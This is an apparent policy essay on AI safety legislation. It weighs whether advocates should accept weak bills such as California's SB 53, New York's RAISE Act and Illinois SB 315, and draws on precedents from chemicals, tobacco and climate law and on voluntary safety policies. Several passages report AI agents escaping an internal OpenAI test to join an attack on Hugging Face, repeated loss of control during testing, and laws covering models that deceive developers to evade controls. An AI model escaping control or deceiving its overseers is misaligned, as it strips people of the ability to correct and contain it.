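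Refusing to support a weak bill may win votes, but it leads to a better law only if several conditions hold. Opponents must be able to stop the bill, since otherwise it will pass without them. Their bargaining position must be likely to improve, either because different people will soon be in charge or because the same people will want something different. Accepting the weak law must also make a strong one less likely. Otherwise, there is no point in going without the weak one in the meantime. Finally, the harm done while waiting must be bearable, and this condition is harder to meet as timelines shorten.

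Holding out for a better law has both succeeded and failed in Congress. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush offered tax credits to employers who voluntarily gave family leave. Democrats refused and sent him a bill that made leave mandatory, which he vetoed in September. Bill Clinton won the election in November and signed the mandatory version the following February. In 1974 President Nixon proposed health insurance for most Americans, largely through their employers. Labour unions urged Democrats to hold out for the bigger majority they expected from that year's elections. Democrats won that majority, but no comparable law passed until 2010. In both cases the refusers were right about the election, but the unions wrongly assumed that a friendlier Congress would put health insurance first.

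### How SB 1047 became SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent critical harms such as mass casualties, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rented them large amounts of computing power would have had to verify their customers' identities. According to the California Legislature's text of the bill, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year from January 2026, and the attorney general could have requested the unredacted report.

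By then Wiener had made large concessions. In August 2024, partly at Anthropic's request, he removed a planned state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying to it. He replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty of reasonable care. He also limited civil penalties to cases where a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

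Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Yet the law he signed a year later also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. CSIS reports that legislators considered a way to bring smaller developers under the law, then abandoned it. Newsom's objection was therefore a poor guide to what he would sign.

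Newsom commissioned a panel of experts, whose June 2025 report favoured transparency and outside verification. Senator Scott Wiener used the report to expand SB 53, then a narrower bill, into a transparency bill (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The July version required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Developers don't have to use outside evaluators and only have to disclose whether they did. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

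SB 53 kept SB 1047's published safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It dropped the duty of reasonable care, the audits, the shutdown requirement and the duties on computing providers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) adds that late amendments narrowed whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The law may not protect a software engineer who happens to discover a danger, and it does not protect contractors, whom SB 1047 would have covered.

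Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months according to the National Law Review. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) reports that the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, by particular routes, including expert help with weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and a model evading its developer's control.

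The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, so Frazier's worry about fines being too small has some merit. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $100 million for a $1 billion training run, but only after harm or an imminent threat.

### New York's amendments and Illinois's audits

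The RAISE Act that Salib defended was stronger than the one New York now has. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to implement "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of disaster, with fines of $10 million to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul, who reportedly wanted to replace the whole text with California's, signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it in the next session.

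The amended act drops the duty to implement safeguards and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also leaves out the whistleblower protection that an early version included. Legislators did secure some provisions that California's law lacks. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours and file ownership details with the state. New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act, although Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as closely as a federal department could. The definition of a disaster also widened to include loss of control, and its threshold fell from 100 deaths to 50.

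In June 2025, Salib described the choice as one between the RAISE Act and nothing, but Hochul had not yet agreed to the bill. Anyone who had supported it because of the safeguards had to decide again in December whether what remained was worth having.

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. It resembles the California and New York laws but requires large developers to hire independent auditors, a requirement both of those states had considered and dropped. So the two earlier laws, which lacked audits, did not stop a third state from requiring them.

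| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed September 2024 | In force January 2026 | In force January 2027 | Enacted 2026 |
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish and follow a safety plan | Publish and follow a safety plan | Publish and follow a safety plan |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours (Future of Privacy Forum) or 15 days (CSIS) |
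| Mandatory outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million for later violations |

The three enacted laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. It is uncertain how much Illinois's audits will add, because companies will pay their own auditors and Bullock expects this to favour lenient ones. He blames the state's limited capacity for this rather than the drafting.

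### What SB 53 has changed in practice

SB 53 has made voluntary safety plans enforceable without raising their quality. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose, so xAI's sparse plan complies, and Bullock sees no realistic way for the state to demand more.

The first public accusation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of ignoring its own plan when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. Its plan called for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had not put them in place.

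OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It admitted that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. Encode's Nathan Calvin read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no fine under SB 53 seems to have become public since.

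A year earlier, this dispute would have been about a broken promise, but SB 53 made it about a possible legal violation, and OpenAI had to explain its reading of the plan in public. However, the company also writes the plan that the state will hold it to. A developer that expects lawyers to read every sentence has a reason to promise less or to word its promises vaguely.

A harder case came in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents that had escaped from an internal test took part in an attack on Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting.

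*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains how such a serious incident could fall outside the law. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI's agents arguably met some of these conditions but that the last would be hard to prove. Investigators often need a report before they can tell whether a model was being deceptive, but the law requires a report only once that deception has been established.

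New York and Illinois use the same definition word for word. Salib saw copying between states as a way to avoid conflicting rules. It has mostly prevented such conflicts, but it has also reproduced this gap in both states.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Its definition of an incident included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of a developer's controls, but the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, which OpenAI could have contested too. Calvin told Mission Local that SB 1047's audits and safety duties could have helped prevent such incidents. That is plausible, but a yearly audit might easily miss agents that escape over a few weeks. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have moved state policy forward by very roughly two years. Its basic duties would have begun in January 2025, one year before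 those in SB 53.

Most of what the public knows about the attack came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's own disclosures and outside researchers working within limits that OpenAI set. California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI also admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta sued the company on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes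 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

The suit complicates Salib's comparison between an AI safety law and nothing. Without such a law, a state still has consumer protection and nuisance law, which California has used against OpenAI more forcefully than it has publicly used SB 53. But these laws are poor tools for prevention, since Bonta opened his investigation only after a widely publicized attack.

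SB 53 may be having more effect than outsiders can see. The state has set up a confidential channel for incident reports and risk summaries, which are exempt from public records requests. According to McGuireWoods (2025), the state will publish anonymised information about incidents every year from 2027. Until then, outsiders have little evidence by which to judge the law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

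### Whether holding out would have paid

Wiener could have withdrawn SB 53 in September 2025 and waited for a better offer, but Gilmour's conditions were not promising. Newsom would be governor until January 2027, California's legislature had not overridden a veto in more than four decades, and nobody could have counted on a dramatic AI incident the following summer.

The incident changed Newsom's position. In September 2026 he signed two laws that set standards for independent AI auditors and create a state registry of them (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The same month he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) presents as a revival of parts of SB 1047.

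The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. They include emergency shutdown orders, mandatory testing by licensed auditors, a 48-hour deadline for incident reports and limits on using AI to design AI, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Companies would also have to show that they can shut down their models. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, as Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports. The legislature has not yet voted on any of this.

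A better offer therefore arrived about a year after SB 53 became law. Refusing SB 53 would have been the right choice only if the law delayed that offer or made it worse. There is a little evidence that it gave Newsom political cover. When Mission Local asked in September about the veto of SB 1047, his spokesperson pointed to SB 53 as proof that he had dealt with frontier AI. But his order to the agencies followed within about ten days. SB 53's failure to apply to the Hugging Face attack had also become an argument for strengthening the law, which even OpenAI had requested in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Accepting the weak law seems to have done California's advocates little harm.

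Refusal worked better for Governors Newsom and Hochul, who each got a lighter bill because they could block the original and were willing to do so. In his last months in office, Newsom asked for audits and a shutdown requirement, both of which had been in the bill he vetoed.

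## Whether weak rules lead to stronger ones or block them

Advocates who refuse weak laws often fear that those laws will become hard to replace, while those who accept them often hope they will lead to stronger ones. SB 53 did not stop California's officials from proposing tougher rules a year later, but one state over one year is limited evidence that weak laws don't block stronger ones.

Both effects are hard to measure because they depend on what would have happened without the weak rule. When a strong law follows a weak one, the weak law may have helped, or rising public alarm may have produced both. When no strong law follows, the weak law may have blocked it, or a strong one may never have had enough votes to pass.

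### How a weak rule could block or build

A weak rule can satisfy the demand for regulation, because voters who wanted action see that Congress has acted, and legislators can point to the vote when anyone asks for more.

Companies may also hire staff and sign contracts to comply with the rule, so changing it would then cost them money. A large developer that already complies may defend the rule against both repeal and tightening, especially if compliance is expensive for smaller rivals.

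A statute can also block stronger rules by forbidding states or other agencies from doing more, or by setting a standard of proof that regulators later fail to meet in court. This can happen even when most people want a stronger rule.

But a weak rule can also lead to stronger ones. The agency that enforces it gains expertise, which is Bullock's main reason for starting early. Compulsory reports give the agency information that only the companies had. The law also sets a precedent, with definitions and thresholds that later bills can copy. It may also create groups that benefit from the rule and lobby to extend it. Illinois's audit requirement, for example, should create firms that make their money from AI audits. Those firms will probably want more auditing, but they have little reason to support a halt that would leave them nothing to audit.

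### Experiments on small requests and mild measures

Psychologists have studied a small-scale version of the stepping-stone effect since the 1960s. In a foot-in-the-door experiment, researchers ask people for a small favour and later for a bigger one, then compare them with people who heard only the bigger request. In 1983, Beaman and colleagues pooled the first fifteen years of this research and found a weak effect that was missing or reversed in many studies. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a 1984 meta-analysis by Dillard and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.17 between hearing the small request and agreeing to the larger one, even under the best conditions. The effect required a socially worthy cause, but the delay between the two requests made no difference.

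*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), a much larger review, is slightly more encouraging. It combined 217 results from about 31,000 people. Doing one good thing reliably led to another only in foot-in-the-door studies with worthy requests, where the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations. Moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel free to behave worse, appeared reliably only when researchers measured bad behaviour, such as cheating. A good deed did not reliably make people less willing to do another.

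Some advocates prefer to start with a demand they expect to be rejected, hoping that a milder one will then look reasonable. The evidence for this tactic, called door-in-the-face, is poor. Dillard and colleagues found that it worked only when the second request came soon after the first, but legislatures usually take months or years between one bill and the next. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) found a small effect on whether people agreed to a request and no significant effect on whether they followed through.

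These experiments are weak evidence about Congress, because in them the same person hears both requests and nobody lobbies in between. The members who vote on a second AI law may not have voted on the first, and companies that tolerated the first may spend heavily to defeat the second.

Six experiments published in 2019 come closer because they tested satisfied demand in policy choices. Participants considered a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some were also offered a nudge, a rule that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out, and could choose both policies. In the first experiment, 70% supported the tax when it was the only policy on offer, but 55% did when the nudge was also available.

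In another experiment, the green nudge cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%, while a nudge about retirement savings left it unchanged at about 44%, so people were not simply reluctant to choose two policies. Support also fell among 641 graduates of a public policy school, over half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy. The tax was supported by 76% of those who considered it first and 59% of those who considered the nudge first. Some of the other drops were small enough to be due to chance.

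These results support the fear of entrenchment, but they come from hypothetical questions answered a few minutes apart. The tax would also have cost the participants money, which gave them a reason to prefer a painless substitute. Most of the direct cost of strong AI rules would fall on companies, so voters may be less tempted by a weak substitute, though legislators who worry about economic growth or competition with China may be more tempted.

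In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. Support rose to 72% when the researchers explained that the nudge would do little about emissions, and the explanation did not reduce support for the nudge. An advocate who endorses a transparency law might likewise preserve support for stronger rules by explaining how little the law does to stop a dangerous model, probably without reducing support for the law much.

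### Climate policy in the right order

Climate researchers have studied whether mild policies lead to stricter ones, an idea they call policy sequencing. Subsidies for clean energy create companies and workers who benefit from it and then support tougher measures against fossil fuels. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) calls this a "green spiral", a term from the political scientist Nina Kelsey.

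Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, examined 15 countries that had adopted a national carbon price by 2020. In 12 of them, carbon pricing tended to come after every other type of climate policy. On average, the carbon price came between 5 and 18 years after the other policies. They also counted how many of 48 possible combinations of policy type and economic sector each country had used. Countries adopting a carbon price in a given year had used about 11 more combinations than countries without one, and adopters that had used more tended to set higher prices.

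The order is clear, but it is not clear that the earlier policies caused the later ones, and Linsenmeier and colleagues do not claim that they did. A country that cares about the climate will probably adopt more climate policies of every kind. All 15 countries also ended up with a carbon price, so we cannot tell from them how often mild measures fail to lead to stronger ones.

Survey evidence has a similar limit. In *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023) surveyed Swiss voters just before a 2021 referendum in which an amendment to the country's main climate law narrowly lost. Voters who thought earlier policies had worked were more willing to accept higher carbon prices, but people who like climate policy may judge all of it more favorably.

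Others doubt that starting gently saves much effort. In Jessica Green's model of the US economy, summarised in *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (University of Toronto School of the Environment, 2026), a country that starts with subsidies still needs penalties of similar size later. Pahle et al. (2017) report that supporters of carbon pricing worry that weaker policies will crowd it out and that the gradual approach will be too slow.

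Weak climate policies seem to lead to stronger ones mainly because subsidies build an industry that competes with fossil fuels. AI transparency laws create no such rival to the frontier developers, which keep growing in the meantime and are the companies a stronger law would restrain. Auditors and testing firms could become a counterweight, but they are tiny by comparison and the developers are their customers.

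### Forty years of a weak chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 is the most discouraging precedent. *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), a history by former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials, describes five years of stalemate that ended in compromises as Congress adjourned in an election year. So without those compromises, there would probably have been no law, at least for a while.

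The Toxic Substances Control Act let the EPA restrict any chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", but it effectively exempted about 62,000 chemicals already on the market (Schmidt 2016, *TSCA 2.0*). Before the EPA could order tests on one of these, it had to show that the chemical might be dangerous, which it often couldn't do without the tests. After thirty years, the EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 of them, according to testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office (Stephenson 2006, *Chemical Regulation*). A later GAO statement, also titled *Chemical Regulation*, reported that the EPA had banned or limited only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

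In 1989 the EPA tried to use the Toxic Substances Control Act to ban almost all products containing asbestos, which causes cancer. Industry sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban. The act required the "least burdensome" remedy, and the EPA had not shown that milder measures, such as labels, would be inadequate. Proving this would have taken an almost impossibly large study. The EPA did not attempt another comprehensive ban under the original act. The FRONTIER Act's shutdown power might run into similar trouble if judges demanded more proof of an imminent catastrophe than officials could gather in time.

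The weak law did give the EPA information and expertise. Companies had to tell the EPA when they learned that a chemical posed a substantial risk, and Auer and colleagues count over 20,000 such reports since 1977. In the late 1990s, the agency learned from these reports that PFOS, a stain repellent, had spread through people and wildlife worldwide. The manufacturer agreed to stop making it, and the EPA then restricted about 270 related chemicals. The agency's scientists also learned to predict a new chemical's toxicity from its structure, because companies didn't have to supply test results.

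But pressure for a stronger law came mostly from outside the agency. States passed their own laws to fill the gap. Washington banned certain flame retardants, for example, and California required a state list of chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. Manufacturers found it hard to sell one product under ten different laws, and their trade association eventually accepted that the federal act needed reform. The Environmental Defense Fund (2016), which took part in the negotiations, traces the reform to talks in 2004 and a 2005 bill meant mainly to show that Congress was interested. A bipartisan bill followed in 2013, and President Obama signed the final law in June 2016.

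The new law was a compromise that legislators had argued over for three years. It removed the "least burdensome" test and required the EPA to review existing chemicals, but it also took away some of the states' power to go further than the agency. States kept the rules they had made before April 2016.

The reformed law has had mixed results. In March 2024, the EPA banned the last type of asbestos still entering the country, 35 years after its first attempt (Roll Call's *EPA finalizes ban on all remaining uses and importation of asbestos* (2024)). National Law Review reports that the new ban faces a challenge in the same appeals court. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Republican Shelley Moore Capito complained that chemical reviews were running months and sometimes years past their deadlines. Democrat Tom Carper, the committee's chair, acknowledged the delays and blamed years of insufficient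 resources (Environmental Law Institute, 2024). One missed deadline let states regulate more than a dozen chemicals again, according to Holland & Knight's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026). By mid-2026, committees in both houses had drafted significant changes to the law (Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*).

### The cigarette label

Both sides can cite the history of cigarette labels. After the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health, the Federal Trade Commission proposed requiring a warning on packs and advertisements, preferably one saying that cigarettes were dangerous and could cause death from cancer. Congress instead passed a milder law in 1965. Packs had to say only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and advertisements did not need a warning. For four years, no state or federal agency could require more.

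The tobacco companies wanted that last clause. A lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court in 1991 that the industry had asked Congress in 1965 to override state rules, and that Congress had done so. Health groups denounced the bill as too weak, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965*. A New York Times editorial preserved by the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy called it "a shocking piece of special-interest legislation". The historian Allan Brandt, interviewed by Friedman for History.com, agrees that the rules were very weak but thinks they proved that Congress could regulate a powerful industry.

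Stronger rules came fairly soon. The bar on other rules was due to expire in mid-1969, and regulators were preparing to act when it did. Congress then passed a law that strengthened the label and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. In 1984 it replaced the single warning with four that companies had to rotate, as *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965* recounts. The expiry date probably contributed more to this progress than the label did, because it forced Congress to decide again.

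But the 1969 law also gave the industry broader and permanent protection from state rules on cigarette advertising. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate tobacco in the 1990s, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it had no power to do so, partly because Congress had already dealt with tobacco through the labelling laws. Congress did not give the agency that power until 2009. The weak law of 1965 thus led to a stronger one within about four years, but it also helped to block much stronger regulation by the FDA for about nine years.

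Nobody could have foreseen all of this from the law's text. In 2008 the Supreme Court was still deciding how far the federal cigarette labelling law overrode state law, and it ruled five to four that the law did not bar the state claims before it (Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009)).

### A disclosure law that grew

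A more hopeful precedent is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 in response to a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, that had killed thousands of people two years earlier. It required American factories to report each year how much of certain chemicals they released, but set no limit on the releases. Auer and colleagues describe it as the first EPA programme under a statute whose only purpose was to inform the public.

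The first figures, published in 1989, showed that factories were putting more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year. Supporters of stricter rules used that number in the debate over the Clean Air Act, and in 1990 Congress ordered the EPA to set emission standards for 189 toxic air pollutants. During the 1990s the EPA roughly doubled the number of chemicals in the inventory and added industries such as mining and power generation, so that over 20,000 facilities now report. In 1991 the agency challenged companies to halve their releases of 17 priority chemicals by 1995, and they did so early. Companies estimate their own releases, so some of the reported cuts may reflect new ways of counting.

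The inventory led to a stronger law in about four years because its reports were public and gave numbers that anyone could compare across factories. Current AI laws mostly lack these features. Each developer designs its own safety plan, so the plans are hard to compare, and California keeps individual incident reports confidential. The EPA could also expand the inventory without new legislation from Congress, while California's officials cannot change SB 53's definition of an incident themselves.

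The inventory and the cigarette label led to stronger laws in about four years, while carbon pricing took 5 to 18 years and chemicals took 40. If dangerous AI arrives in 2028, most weak rules would have too little time either to lead to stronger ones or to become entrenched and block them.

### Voluntary safety policies, from pledge to statute

AI safety advocates had the same dispute in 2023 over rules that companies wrote for themselves. That September, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which listed dangerous capabilities and promised to pause training stronger models if the matching safeguards were not ready. METR, then called ARC Evals, encouraged other companies to adopt similar policies.

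Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) as company commitments to stop under specified conditions, which governments could then make compulsory. Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that he expected the policies to make effective regulation more likely, and that he would have had significant reservations if he had expected them to make it less likely. Siméon Campos objected in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the policies never said how much risk was acceptable, and that calling them "responsible" gave policymakers false comfort.

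Hubinger and Christiano were right that the policies would set a precedent. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. SB 53 then required such frameworks in California, two years after Anthropic published the first one. There is little sign that the voluntary policies satisfied the demand for legislation, at least in the states.

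But legislators copied the document without the promise to stop. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its plan, but the plan doesn't have to include any condition for stopping. Campos's worry about acceptable risk also remains, since each company still sets its own thresholds.

The companies have meanwhile loosened their promises. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) found firm commitments to halt or withhold models without the required safeguards, but also a clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without them. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were not ready, arguing that a pause by one company would not help if less careful rivals carried on.

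Mengesha sees some merit in published conditional rules, but considers this one a relaxation of commitments. It also shows that a company won't keep to a voluntary policy for long if it fears its rivals, and that only a law or an enforceable agreement can bind those rivals too.

California's SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic's change, which came less than two months after the law took effect. The law requires a developer to publish any important change to its plan within 30 days and explain why it made the change. The state can fine a company for breaking its plan, but not for weakening the plan beforehand.

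### Laws that shrank after they passed

Legislators can cut back a weak law, although advocates who accept one usually treat it as a minimum that later legislators will build on. Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, did not discriminate unlawfully. After heavy lobbying, legislators postponed the start of these duties from February to June 2026, then rewrote the law before the June date. The new version drops the general duty of care and mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system has influenced a decision about them.

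The European Union followed a similar course with part of its AI Act. The rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring or policing, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone most of these rules to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

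In both places legislators weakened costly duties that had not yet begun. Before a duty starts, companies can see what it will cost, but no agency has used it and nobody has benefited from it, so it has strong opponents and few defenders. Legislators left the timetable unchanged for the EU's rules on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Neither of the weakened laws was mainly about catastrophic risk, and a frontier AI law affects far fewer companies, so it may attract less opposition. New York's RAISE Act is vulnerable to the same kind of weakening until its duties begin in January.

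For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European specialists in 2024, mostly academics, officials and think-tank staff. The specialists broadly agreed that whether AI regulation lasts would depend more on how authorities carry it out than on its scope or technical details. The panel was small and included very few people from industry.

### Soft commitments with and without a law behind them

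The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, shows how a voluntary promise can work when a law backs it. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models must decide in advance which risks they consider unacceptable, assess their models against those limits and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

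The AI Act still applies to Meta, even though it refused to sign the code. The Act requires developers of such models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a company that rejects the code has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't. A signatory that rewrites its safety plan still has to satisfy both the code and the regulator; California's law does not require this. The Commission has had the power to issue fines for only four months, which is too short a time to show whether it will use that power against a large American company.

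No such law backs the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web, they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could be useful, since California's reporting rules did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

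The Paris Call is evidence that soft commitments don't naturally grow stronger. Fewer companies signed it than had signed the Seoul pledge two and a half years earlier, although AI had since become far more capable and the summer's incidents had alarmed governments. Google and Meta signed the Seoul pledge but not the Paris Call.

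## Giving up state laws in exchange for a federal law

Winning a binding federal law requires bigger concessions than winning promises like the Paris Call. Many Republicans in Congress will accept such a law only if it replaces state laws, and much of the industry wants the same. In autumn 2025 Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047, suggested terms on which AI safety advocates might agree to this. A week later Anton Leicht, now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, took up the idea and argued that advocates should bargain quickly.

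### The trade Ball and Leicht proposed

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht proposed that Congress pass narrow but strong safety rules for frontier developers and, in exchange, override a broader set of state AI laws. Companies would escape some state rules unrelated to catastrophic risk, and advocates would promise not to add provisions on other harms to the federal bill. Ball's version would largely have written California's SB 53 into federal law. Leicht thought this offered too little, since SB 53 did not seem to be in much danger at the time. He wanted at least light testing before release, or some basic regulation of the companies themselves.

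He thought advocates should hurry because he expected them to lose influence as voters began to care about AI's effects on jobs and children. The next Congress would not sit until January 2027, which was a long wait given how fast AI was progressing, and by then the parties might have made AI a campaign issue. Even if Democrats won the midterms, he doubted that the Senate would pass a bill only they supported.

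Leicht also worried about political spending. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had just launched Leading the Future, a political fund with $100 million to spend on elections. Leicht feared that the fund could get congressional offices to stop talking to safety groups just by phoning them with a list of names. Donors who cared about safety could defend some legislators but not all. A deal would free both sides to spend their money elsewhere.

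Some advocates preferred to wait for the technology investors and officials around President Trump, often called the tech right, to lose favour. In a second essay, Leicht warned that populists who understood AI less well would probably replace the tech right. He added that the tech right kept Republicans divided over AI, which gave outsiders room to influence policy.

The negotiations were to start in private, because a group that publicly offered to trade away state laws would anger its allies even if the deal failed, and might look desperate to the other side. So groups with few allies to lose would signal that they were open to talks, researchers would publish a counterproposal, and more senior people would join as agreement came closer. Groups that belonged to a coalition could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the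 bill. Leicht thought even failed talks would help by showing opponents that safety advocates do not favour every regulation.

### Objections to the premises

The case for hurrying has held up only partly. The midterms gave Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56 to 44 Senate majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Advocates who waited will therefore face a Congress more willing to regulate AI than the one Leicht wanted to bargain with. He may still be right about the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

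Leicht also saw no obvious way for frontier safety to become a prominent issue, and doubted that alarming incidents would be enough. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock reports that Trahan cited Mythos as her reason for supporting a federal bill, and that officials who had dismissed the national security risks of AI began to take them seriously. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Frontier safety became important to Congress in its own right, at least for a while, without any deal.

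His two essays are somewhat inconsistent about how well political spending works. In the second, he argues that heavy spending worked for the cryptocurrency industry because few voters cared about the issue, and that it will work less well on AI because voters do care. He still thought safety advocates would be easier targets than populists. But if public concern weakens the fund's threats, advocates have less reason to give up state laws in exchange for protection from the fund.

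A trade also needs a partner who can deliver it. By Leicht's own account, the tech right had few voters behind it and got its way mainly on subjects that nobody else cared about. The White House wanted to give much less in return for preemption. Its March 2026 legislative framework called for Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" but opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). In June, the White House and senators were working on a package combining preemption with rules on child safety and digital replicas. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the House's bipartisan proposal was not the likely vehicle for AI policy in that Congress.

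The private method also has a drawback. A group that criticises a bill in public but quietly tells legislators not to worry about the criticism is misleading its allies, who will have good reason not to trust its next statement if they find out.

### Pressure on the states

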